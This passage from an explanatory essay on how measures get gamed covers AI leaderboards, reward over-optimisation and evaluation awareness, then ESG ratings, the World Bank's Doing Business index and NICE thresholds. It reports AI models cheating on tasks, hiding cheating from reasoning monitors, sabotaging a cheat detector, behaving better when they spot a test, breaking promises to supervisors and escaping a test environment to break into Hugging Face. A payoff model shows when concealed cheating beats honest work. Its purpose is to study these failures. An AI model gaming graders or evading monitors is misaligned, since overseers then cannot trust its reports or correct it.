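Gaming is also easier to tolerate when the measure is close to something people want for its own sake. A patient who spends three hours in an emergency department instead of five saves two hours, even if the hospital has falsified some of its records. But a longer sustainability report does not help a company's workers unless the company also treats them better.

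## Gaming by AI developers and by AI models

The police officers and hospital managers who gamed their scores generally knew what they were doing. In AI, gaming is clearly deliberate only when a developer chooses or adjusts a model, or the results it publishes, to get a better score. Training can also raise a score through a flaw that nobody has noticed, in which case nobody intends the gaming. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers usually don't want this, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything in the way a police officer does.

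### The best of 27 variants

In early 2025 Chatbot Arena was probably the most influential ranking of AI models. Visitors typed a question, compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The organisers turned the votes into scores with the same kind of formula developers use to train reward models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images. Google tested ten on the main ranking. The researchers found no private tests by university laboratories.

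Testing many versions raises the best score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The highest score will on average be this many standard deviations above the mean:

∫ z × 27 × φ(z) × Φ(z)²⁶ dz ≈ 2.0.

Here φ(z) is the density of the standard normal distribution at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that one variant scores below z. For each possible top score, the expression includes the likelihood that one of the 27 variants gets it while the other 26 score lower. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above the mean, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%.

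Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck mattered. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those were 95% margins, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain a little over 20 points by luck.

Real variants also differ in quality. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their simulations of variants with different underlying quality suggest large gains too, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another gives about 50 from testing 20.

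Choosing the better of two versions is not necessarily gaming, since users may then get a better model. But any gain from luck disappears when somebody tests the model again. A reader who knew that a company had tried 27 variants could discount its score, as one should for any score picked because it was high. Readers of Chatbot Arena could not do this, because its rules did not require companies to disclose how many variants they had tried. The rules also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

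The study does not prove that luck raised Llama 4's score, because the researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private variants. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Companies can also train on the kind of question a test uses. Models on Chatbot Arena receive visitors' questions, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. The contractors in Texarkana used a cruder method, teaching children the answers to particular questions, but in both cases the score rose by more than the general ability it was supposed to measure.

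Developers also usually decide how to present their results. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI changed several figures on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, including its competitors'. On one mathematics test, it lowered the published score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and later raised it to 83%. The changes briefly made Astra look much better than its rivals. OpenAI said that it always verifies results and that adjustments between draft and final versions are normal. Correcting a mistake is not gaming, but readers that afternoon could not tell which figure was right.

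### Over-optimising a reward model

If a reward model slightly overrates answers that sound confident, a model trained on its scores will come to sound more confident, whether or not its answers are right. Researchers call it reward over-optimisation when further training raises the score but makes the answers worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements on every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements. They then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but the score from the large one levelled off and eventually fell.

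When the researchers simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the true gain roughly followed

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and is back to zero at d = 5. A developer would want to stop at the peak. But outside such an experiment nobody has the true curve, only the score that keeps going up. Larger reward models and more data on preferences reduced the problem.

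Longer answers can score higher without being better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that HealthBench, a test of medical answers, can reward length because longer answers have more chances to include something on the marking scheme. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 57.0 to 56.5. This removes an incentive to pad answers, but it also makes the ranking of the two models depend on OpenAI's estimate of how many points extra length adds.

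In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat reward over-optimisation and benchmark gaming as related problems because both involve pressure on a proxy. They warn against using a failure's symptoms to assign it to one of the four variants of Goodhart's law. For example, a true score might fall because of ordinary noise or because the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, and these causes have different remedies.

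Later work suggests that gaming can damage more than the score. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which models learned to cheat on coding exercises that Anthropic had used to train Claude. When researchers asked one of these models to write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials. This resembles Campbell's second claim, that pressure on an indicator can corrupt the activity as well as the figures. But the researchers had told the models how to cheat beforehand, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

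The most serious known case happened in July 2026, during a test of OpenAI models' ability to exploit flaws in software. About 700 separate agents running on the models took part in escaping the test environment and breaking into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they looked for the test's answers. OpenAI models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI called the episode "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Hochberg replies that the conditions behind it are common, since many tests contain impossible tasks and developers build agents to persist.

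### A score that changes what it measures

A reward model's scores shape the behaviour of the model they rate more directly than an ESG rating shapes a company. A company exists before anyone rates it, and most of what it does has other causes. Its managers may read the rating once a year and decide to publish more information. A training run can use a huge number of reward scores to change a model's behaviour before anyone examines the result.

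People also have to notice a flaw in an ordinary measure before they can exploit it. The manager of a Soviet nail factory knew that heavy nails would meet a weight target, and an inspector could have asked why the factory made so many. When an AI model is trained, an answer that happens to exploit a flaw gets a high score, and the model then produces more answers like it. This can happen without any engineer knowing about the flaw, so an investigator may find no decision, memo or guilty official to explain the result.

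AI developers have one advantage over hospital regulators, who cannot copy an emergency department. Developers can train two copies of a model with different scores, change one condition at a time, and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

### Penalties and concealed cheating

The obvious remedy is to penalise a model in training whenever a monitor, often another AI model, catches it cheating. Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, because it often mentions a shortcut.

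This remedy can backfire. In one experiment that Hochberg describes, a model lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions. A monitor that relies on written reasoning can miss such cheating, so a developer may think the penalty has worked. Baker and colleagues, who studied the model, concluded that developers may need to avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if performance suffers.

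Hochberg uses a mathematical model to work out when penalties should have this effect. Completing a task earns a reward of 1, while honest effort, cheating and concealment each subtract from the payoff. The monitor catches concealed cheating less often than open cheating. The penalty takes away the reward for any cheating the monitor catches.

Suppose honest effort lowers the payoff by 0.3, cheating lowers it by 0.05, and concealing the cheating lowers it by another 0.05. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating.

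| Behaviour | Average payoff without penalty | Average payoff with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, open cheating gets the highest reward on every task. The penalty helps on tasks that the model can recognise as solvable, where honest work then gets the highest reward. On impossible tasks, concealed cheating gets the highest reward even with the penalty. Training makes the most rewarded behaviour more common, whether or not the AI system calculates the rewards.

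If a task has a probability w of being impossible, the average reward for honest work is (1 − w) × 0.7. This drops below 0.5 when w is more than about 0.29, so the model may learn to cheat secretly on many tasks that it could have solved. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to make it less rewarding than giving up.

A heavier penalty could also work. In this example, if the monitor never raised a false alarm, a penalty of more than 1.25 times the reward would make concealed cheating worse than giving up. But to set the penalty, the developer has to know that the monitor catches only 40% of concealed cheating, and the developer can't learn this from the cases the monitor flags. A penalty also makes concealed cheating more attractive compared with open cheating.

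Hochberg finds two better options. One is to stop rewarding cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw in the task. Concealed cheating then has a payoff of −0.10 whether or not the monitor catches it. But developers can only repair flaws they know about, so the least visible ones may remain.

The other is to reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, a reward of 0.6 would exceed the 0.5 from concealed cheating on a task that is certainly impossible. If nobody checked the reports, the model could also earn 0.6 by giving up on hard but solvable tasks. If people checked too many, reporting would earn too little on uncertain tasks, and concealed cheating would still earn the most on some of them. Checking about 23% of reports, and giving no reward for any found to be false, would make honest work earn the most below the 0.29 threshold and reporting earn the most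 above it.

Concealed cheating may be very rare when a developer introduces a penalty, so the penalty can seem to work for some time before it fails. Hochberg compares this with bacteria becoming resistant to a drug. The comparison is imperfect because mutations are random, whereas training pushes behaviour towards higher reward, so it could produce concealment as well as select for it. But when Hochberg simulated a more realistic training method, concealed cheating that started out very rare did not always spread within a run. Hochberg identifies conditions under which penalties are dangerous, but the detection rates and costs in real training are mostly unknown.

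Because of this risk, OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training example. It is also expanding the systems that grade completed tasks so that they check how a model did the work and reward it for identifying a broken task. Hochberg recommends a second monitor that is not used in training. A growing gap between the two monitors' results could reveal concealment, much as victim surveys reveal crimes missing from police records.

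### Models that recognise tests

Some English hospitals brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waiting times. A model could do something similar if it can tell that someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure this by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that the situation may be a test.

A researcher said in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model in which their team saw such comments without prompting, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The signs were much stronger in OpenAI's o3. OpenAI has since found that such reasoning increased in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost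 no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

A model can notice a test without gaming it. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" only for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean.

Evaluation awareness can even make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated what a test was for. For example, a model might assume that a test measures persistence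 and push past a warning it would respect in ordinary work.

In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were being tested made no significant difference to the results. Describing the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false. A safety score may therefore depend partly on how well the model guesses what the tester wants.

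In a small outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence describing the task as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For the slightly older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results do not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

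On peralice's wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and in some of the traps it misdescribed its own solutions. peralice's tentative view was that Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and had improved mainly at avoiding recognisable traps. The experiment took only a couple of days, and even the 34% comes from an artificial task, so users can't infer from these figures how often Fable 5.2 would cheat on their work.

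Apollo Research, which tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell whether a model follows its developer's wishes or whatever its grader rewards. Normally the two coincide, so a model's behaviour doesn't show which it follows. According to 凤凰网科技, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although it could not finish the task without editing it.

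A late training version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. In both cases the model mostly did what the grader supposedly rewarded, against the supposed wishes of the company's leaders. The test used a version of an older model in an artificial conflict, but it shows why good behaviour under a well-designed grader may not continue under a poorly designed one.

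The usual measure of evaluation awareness relies on what a model writes, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it generally revealed less in its reasoning, so the true rate may be higher still. Apollo Research had early access to Astra and concluded that, given this awareness, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness as part of the question of whether fixed tests predict behaviour elsewhere. The company also monitors models during training and use, simulates their deployment and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

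### Better behaviour on unfamiliar tests

Some evidence suggests that training can improve a model's conduct as well as its test scores. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several tests, including two that it built after Astra's training ended.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relation to Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% | Built afterwards |
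| Attempts to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | Built afterwards |
| Attacks on a planted shortcut in very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% | No training aimed at this test, but penalties for cheating on other tasks |
| Unintended harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | Included training to take care with consequential actions |

Astra could not have memorised the answers to tests that did not exist yet. It is also encouraging that Astra did not use the planted shortcut, since it solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately and the tasks resembled those in the Hugging Face incident.

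New questions are a good check on a developer who has trained a model for old ones, but a weaker check on a model that recognises tests in general. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned and suggests more modest wording: "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." OpenAI cautions that a zero in one of these tests does not show that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere. The remaining 19% is some reason to doubt that Astra behaves well whenever it notices a test, though Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model can notice a test and still misjudge its purpose.

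OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks taken from its employees' use of its coding tool, which should look less like a test. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor that raised the flags judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often.

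OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to try, so the real effect on the flags could be much smaller. The concern about evasion also applies less to the simulated office work, where OpenAI counted what the models did. Unauthorised transactions, for example, fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and a model can't lower that number just by writing less about its plans.

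## How the rated gain influence over the rating

A rated party that has gained influence over the measure may get a better result without falsifying anything. This differs from a hospital falsifying its waiting times, because the hospital is still trying to meet a target that somebody else chose.

Those being rated can capture a rating in several ways. A drug company that wants the NHS to buy its medicine, for example, could buy a stake in the organisation that assesses the medicine, or become one of its important clients. It could supply the data for the assessment and choose favourable figures. It could persuade the assessors to change their method of calculating the benefit. Or it could accept their calculation and persuade the government to raise the threshold, which is the amount it will pay for each QALY.

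Some influence is useful, because a company usually knows its product better than anyone else and assessors would make avoidable mistakes without its input. To find harmful influence, researchers look for ratings that change when a company's relationship with the rater changes but its conduct does not.

### Shared owners and paying clients

A company can have ties to its ESG rater even though investors pay for most ESG ratings, an arrangement that ought to make raters independent of the companies they rate.

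*The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) studied companies that shared a large shareholder with the rater KLD. KLD belongs to a listed group, so the researchers could trace its main shareholders back to 2010. An investment firm that owns part of both KLD and an oil company has a reason to want a good rating for the oil company, because funds that hold highly rated shares attract more money and earn more in fees.

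These "sister firms" had higher KLD ratings than other companies, but that may be because large investors prefer well-run companies. Better evidence comes from companies that became sister firms because KLD's own shareholders changed. KLD later raised its ratings of these companies, while other raters left theirs unchanged. If the companies had improved, the other raters should have raised their ratings too.

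The effect was stronger when the shared owner held a larger stake in the rater, according to a University of Hong Kong summary of the study. Sister firms that started with high ratings also tended to perform worse on ESG later. The researchers found little sign that the owners had pushed companies to behave better. They found modest evidence that information about minor matters passed through the shared owner, which could raise a rating without any pressure on analysts. They think the owners' influence and interests are the more likely explanation, but they studied only one rater and do not claim to have settled the question.

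Selling other services to rated companies can have a similar effect. In 2019, two large credit raters bought into ESG ratings when Moody's took a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris and S&P bought RobecoSAM's ESG ratings business. Companies pay for their own credit ratings, so those that used Moody's or S&P became valuable clients of their ESG rater's parent company.

*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) compared these clients with other companies before and after the purchases, using more than 25,000 ratings. To allow for real changes in conduct, it measured each rating against the consensus of Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics. Clients' ratings rose by about 17% of a standard deviation relative to non-clients' ratings. The effect is modest. If scores are normally distributed, it would move a company from the middle to ahead of about 57% of the others.

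According to the summary in Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, the two groups' ratings had not been diverging before the purchases. Afterwards, the third of clients with the closest credit-rating relationships gained 0.214 points on the study's scale, and the third with the weakest gained 0.108.

Li and colleagues found that the ESG ratings became less informative about later ESG news. This counts against the innocent explanation that a credit rater could pass private information about its clients to the ESG analysts, who might then discover that the clients were better than they had thought. Such information should have made the ratings more accurate. The clients also issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and the credit raters kept more of these clients' business. The researchers could not see what happened inside the firms, and the three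 raters they used as a benchmark may have biases of their own.

Li and colleagues found less rating inflation in companies with more long-term institutional shareholders, while Tang and colleagues found that such shareholders could cause it. This apparent disagreement may come from whether the investor also owns part of the rater. An investor who only holds the company's shares has some reason to want an honest rating, but an investor who also owns part of the rater can use that influence to get the company a flattering rating.

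### Who supplies the data

Drug companies often pay for studies of whether their own products are good value. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 published studies that reported a cost per QALY. Drug, device or biotechnology companies had sponsored about 30% of them.

Among the sponsored studies, 78% reported a cost below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65% of the others. Only 7% of sponsored studies, compared with 19% of the others, reported a cost above $150,000 per QALY or found that the treatment cost more and did less good. For treatments that cost more and worked better, Xie and Zhou found that sponsored studies reported a 33% lower cost per QALY than the others, after adjusting for the disease, the type of treatment and the study's design.

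A company could get such a result without making anything up. In a hypothetical case, a medicine costs £18,000 more per patient than current care, and its trial lasted two years. If the benefit fades soon after the trial, each patient gains 0.4 QALYs, at £45,000 per QALY. If the benefit lasts several years longer, each patient gains 0.6 QALYs, at £30,000 per QALY. Nobody yet knows which assumption is right, so the company can choose the second.

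The results fit this explanation. Sponsored figures were 35% lower in studies that relied on economic models, where analysts have to choose many such assumptions. They were 12% higher in studies that used patient data from a trial, though that difference could easily be due to chance. There were far fewer trial-based studies, but the margins of error for the two results do not overlap.

Part of the 33% may come from selection, because companies may pay for studies mainly when they expect a good result, or leave those with bad results unpublished. For a health service that relies on published studies, selection is still as misleading as biased assumptions. Xie and Zhou also could not check whether sponsored studies had compared the new treatment with a suitable alternative.

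Quality scores would not have protected such a reader. Among the studies that the registry rated highest for methods and reporting, sponsored results were still 38% lower, and sponsored studies were more likely than others to be in this group. Researchers can describe their assumptions clearly and still choose all of them to favour the sponsor. NICE has some protection because it uses academic groups for independent analyses, but many poorer countries cannot afford this.

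### The World Bank's Doing Business index

For 17 years the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an index that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Some governments changed their laws to improve their rank. In 2020 employees reported that someone had altered the data. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers collected about five million documents and interviewed more than three dozen people. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes changes to four countries' data.

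| Country | Edition | What staff changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Three data points, on starting a business, credit and taxes | Ranked 78th instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | An extra point for legal rights, and less time needed to comply with a sales tax | Overtook Jordan on the list of most improved countries |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | The same tax figure, because its system was similar | No change in rank |
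| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Three reforms left out | Fell off the list of most improved countries |

China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and its officials complained that this ignored their reforms. Meanwhile, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital and needed China's support. In October 2017 the finished report ranked China 85th. China had improved, but countries near it in the ranking had improved more.

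Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff what would happen if they added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff next considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average of the two, but the same rule would have raised other countries too. A few managers then searched for data points open to "reasonable question" that they could change without affecting other countries' results. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. The changes added nearly one point to China's score, enough to move it up seven places.

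An auditor who looked only at the loan law might have accepted the new score. The fault was that the managers started with the rank they wanted and then looked for data to justify it. Georgieva later thanked a senior official for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", Taiwan News reported. The lawyers found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly. Governments often complained to the Bank about their rank. China apparently did not have to bribe or threaten anyone, because the Bank's own managers wanted to please it.

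In Saudi Arabia's case, the Bank also had a commercial interest, because it sold governments advice on economic reform, some of it on subjects the index measured. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who later oversaw it, had predicted in a speech in Saudi Arabia that the Bank's advice would bring large gains in the index. After Djankov told staff to find a way to move Jordan out of first place, they checked Jordan's data, found it correct, and raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Employees worried that countries would appear to be buying a better rank by paying for advice.

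The decisions on Azerbaijan hurt the country, so they were not a case of capture by the rated party. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local experts who supplied data. Staff checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he overruled them on three. The Bank had few written rules about such decisions, so employees who objected could not point to one that he had broken. Many also feared him, and some had short contracts and could have lost the right to live in the United States if the Bank had not renewed those contracts.

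At first the Bank tried to save the index. In December 2020 it published corrections, called the report "a valuable tool" and still planned another edition (World Bank, 2020). On 16 September 2021 it released the lawyers' findings and announced the end of *Doing Business* (World Bank, 2021). The replacement, Business Ready, covered 101 economies in its 2025 edition. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, the detailed data are public and outsiders can reproduce the results. A government can still lobby for a change of method, but it would be harder to hide how the change affected its score.

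### A new threshold in a trade deal

Drug companies gain from a higher cost-effectiveness threshold even if no assessment changes. NICE had not formally raised its threshold range since its creation in 1999. The industry's trade association wanted the threshold to double, and in September 2025 it reported that some companies were threatening to withdraw investment from the UK, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. The US government wanted other countries to pay what it considered their fair share of drug development costs.

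On 1 December 2025 the UK and US governments announced a deal under which British medicines would enter the United States without tariffs for at least three years. In return, the UK agreed to raise NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, increase spending on new medicines from 0.3% to at least 0.6% of GDP by 2036, and reduce the share of sales that companies pay back to the health service.

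Ministers had no formal power to set the threshold, so they changed the regulations in March 2026 to give themselves that power. NICE (2025) said this would not let them intervene more broadly in its methods or decisions. If a medicine failed under the old range but might pass under the new one, NICE held back the rejection. When the new range took effect in April, NICE automatically added £5,000 to the threshold for these medicines, so they could pass on the same evidence without going back to the committee.

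The higher ceiling's effect on prices may matter more than the three to five extra approvals a year that NICE expects. Suppose a medicine adds 0.5 QALYs. With a ceiling of £30,000 per QALY, the company can charge up to £15,000 more than current care costs, and with a ceiling of £35,000, up to £17,500 more. The earlier example at £32,000 per QALY passes only under the new ceiling, so its patients may gain. But if the company would have sold the first medicine at the old maximum price, the NHS may now pay £2,500 more for the same benefit.

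The first evidence on how committees use the new range comes from the consultants Bean, Monteil and Hewitt. Their *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds* compares 12 positive decisions made since April 2026 with 13 from April to June 2025.

| Position relative to the range | Old range (£20,000–£30,000) | New range (£25,000–£35,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Below | 1 | 1 |
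| Lower end | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 6 | 5 |
| Upper end | 2 | 3 |
| Above | 0 | 1 |

Four of the 12 new decisions were at the upper end or above, compared with two of the 13 old ones. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 28% of the time, so this is weak evidence that committees have become more generous within the range. But the middle of the new range is £30,000, which was the top of the old one, so a committee that still chooses the middle now accepts £5,000 more per QALY.

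Committees seem to have kept to the old rule until ministers replaced it. In *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs*, Kievit, Ackermann and colleagues examined 53 appraisals from the preceding year and found no notable move towards higher costs after the December announcement. Companies that wanted higher prices therefore had more to gain by lobbying ministers than by lobbying committees.

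### Health lost elsewhere

Paying more for medicines displaces other care. Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that this other care produces one QALY for about £13,000. Later estimates from the same research group are as low as £6,000, and the health department uses £15,000 when it assesses its own policies. At £15,000 per QALY, the £35,000 that NICE may now accept for one QALY could produce about 2.3 QALYs elsewhere in the health service.

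OHE (2015) criticised the 2015 estimate, arguing that a shortage of data had forced the researchers to make many strong assumptions. The Office of Health Economics (OHE) received funding from the drug industry's trade association, which is a reason to read its criticism with care. But one of the researchers worked at the OHE, and several others, including Claxton, had done research or consultancy for drug manufacturers or similar companies. They still published a figure that the industry disliked. The true cost of a QALY elsewhere would also have to be more than twice the department's figure before paying £35,000 became a net gain in health.

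*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, *BMJ*, July 2026) estimates that the whole deal would cost the English NHS an additional £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths. Most of the cost comes from the promise to spend more of GDP on new medicines, so the figure does not measure the effect of the threshold alone. The government disputes the death estimates. A spokesperson told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the deal would improve access to medicines "without taking essential funding from our frontline NHS services". Cross and colleagues reply that the NHS has to pay for the deal from budgets set six months before it.

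*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a reply to the *BMJ* article, objects that the article counts the health lost elsewhere but none of the health that the medicines provide. The criticism is fair but probably does not reverse the result. Suppose the NHS spends another £100 million on medicines that cost £35,000 per QALY and that it would not otherwise have bought. Patients gain about 2,900 QALYs, but the same money could have produced about 6,700 at £15,000 each. The gain is smaller if some of the money only raises the price of medicines the NHS would have bought anyway. However, prices often fall by more than 90% after patents and similar protections expire, which makes a new medicine better value in the long run than this calculation suggests.

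The reply also applies the *BMJ* method to recent pay rises for resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, to argue that the method would produce alarming totals for almost any large spending commitment. That is a good reason not to make the comparison with pandemic deaths that Cross and colleagues made. But it doesn't show that the lost care is imaginary, since money spent on pay also can't be spent on other things.

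The government's case rests partly on benefits outside the health service. AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge in September 2025, complaining about British prices. In April 2026 it announced £300 million of investment in Cambridge and Macclesfield, which its chief executive and the prime minister both attributed to the new arrangement. That equals about 12 weeks of the deal's extra cost in 2028, which Cross and colleagues put at £25 million a week. Other companies may invest too, and the tariff exemption has some value, though Cross and colleagues say it is worth less since a US Supreme Court ruling cut the proposed tariff from 100% to 10%.

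### Capture or legitimate policy

Elected ministers may reasonably decide how much a public health service pays for medicines. OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* argues that the threshold should reflect society's priorities, including economic growth. NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, said that it was right for the government to decide on spending. But Bangor University's *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* (2026) reports that he had told the *Financial Times* that further increases would bring diminishing returns and that there were better ways to support investment.

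The companies had asked for the threshold to double, but the top of the range rose by a sixth. Ministers also announced the change and applied it to every company's medicines, whereas the World Bank's managers secretly altered particular countries' data. Anyone who disagrees with the new range can still compare a medicine's cost with the old range, at least where the price is public.

Still, the industry pressed for a change in the threshold its own products must meet, and won part of what it wanted. Ministers have not published evidence for choosing £25,000 to £35,000, and by July 2026 the health department had not released its impact assessment. Both the *BMJ* article and the reply to it call for publication. The decision is therefore best described as a legitimate use of ministers' authority that also gave the industry influence over the threshold. It is hard to say how much influence,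 because the US government was also pressing for higher prices.

The change also makes NICE's verdicts harder to interpret. On Claxton and colleagues' estimate, many medicines judged "cost-effective" under the old range already did less good than the care they displaced, though a reader might take the term to mean that they did at least as much. Now the threshold also includes an unstated payment for trade and investment. occamresearch's *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer* proposes that the extra money for the NHS come from the Treasury, or that the drug manufacturers who benefit from the deal contribute to it. The country would still pay, but voters could see how much it was paying to avoid tariffs, and the threshold could go back to measuring health.

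### Rules for ESG raters

The European Union has dealt with capture of ESG ratings mainly by requiring raters to disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest. Its regulation, which has applied since July 2026, also requires them to obtain authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority or, if they are based abroad, to qualify through another approved route. The proposal for the regulation cited Li and colleagues' findings.

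An ESG rater may not sell credit ratings or consultancy from the same legal entity, but another company in its group may. This makes it harder for one manager to trade a good ESG rating for a credit-rating contract, but the parent company still has an interest in keeping the client. The ESG raters that Moody's and S&P bought were already separate subsidiaries. Supervisors will have to check whether analysts are independent in practice, for example by repeating Li and colleagues' comparison of clients with non-clients.

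The EU rules let raters choose their own methods, so a rater can still change its formula to suit a client. Disclosure helps only if someone checks who gained from the change.

The UK plans to have its Financial Conduct Authority regulate ESG raters from June 2028, also focusing on transparency, governance and conflicts of interest. Neither regime covers AI evaluators, whose work may depend on money or access from the companies they assess.

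## Who controls the evaluation of AI

AI developers can influence their evaluators through the same four channels: money and access, data, method, and thresholds. There is good evidence that they have these opportunities and use some of them, but much less that a developer has made an outside evaluator change its conclusions, though contracts could keep such a case secret.

### Who pays the testers

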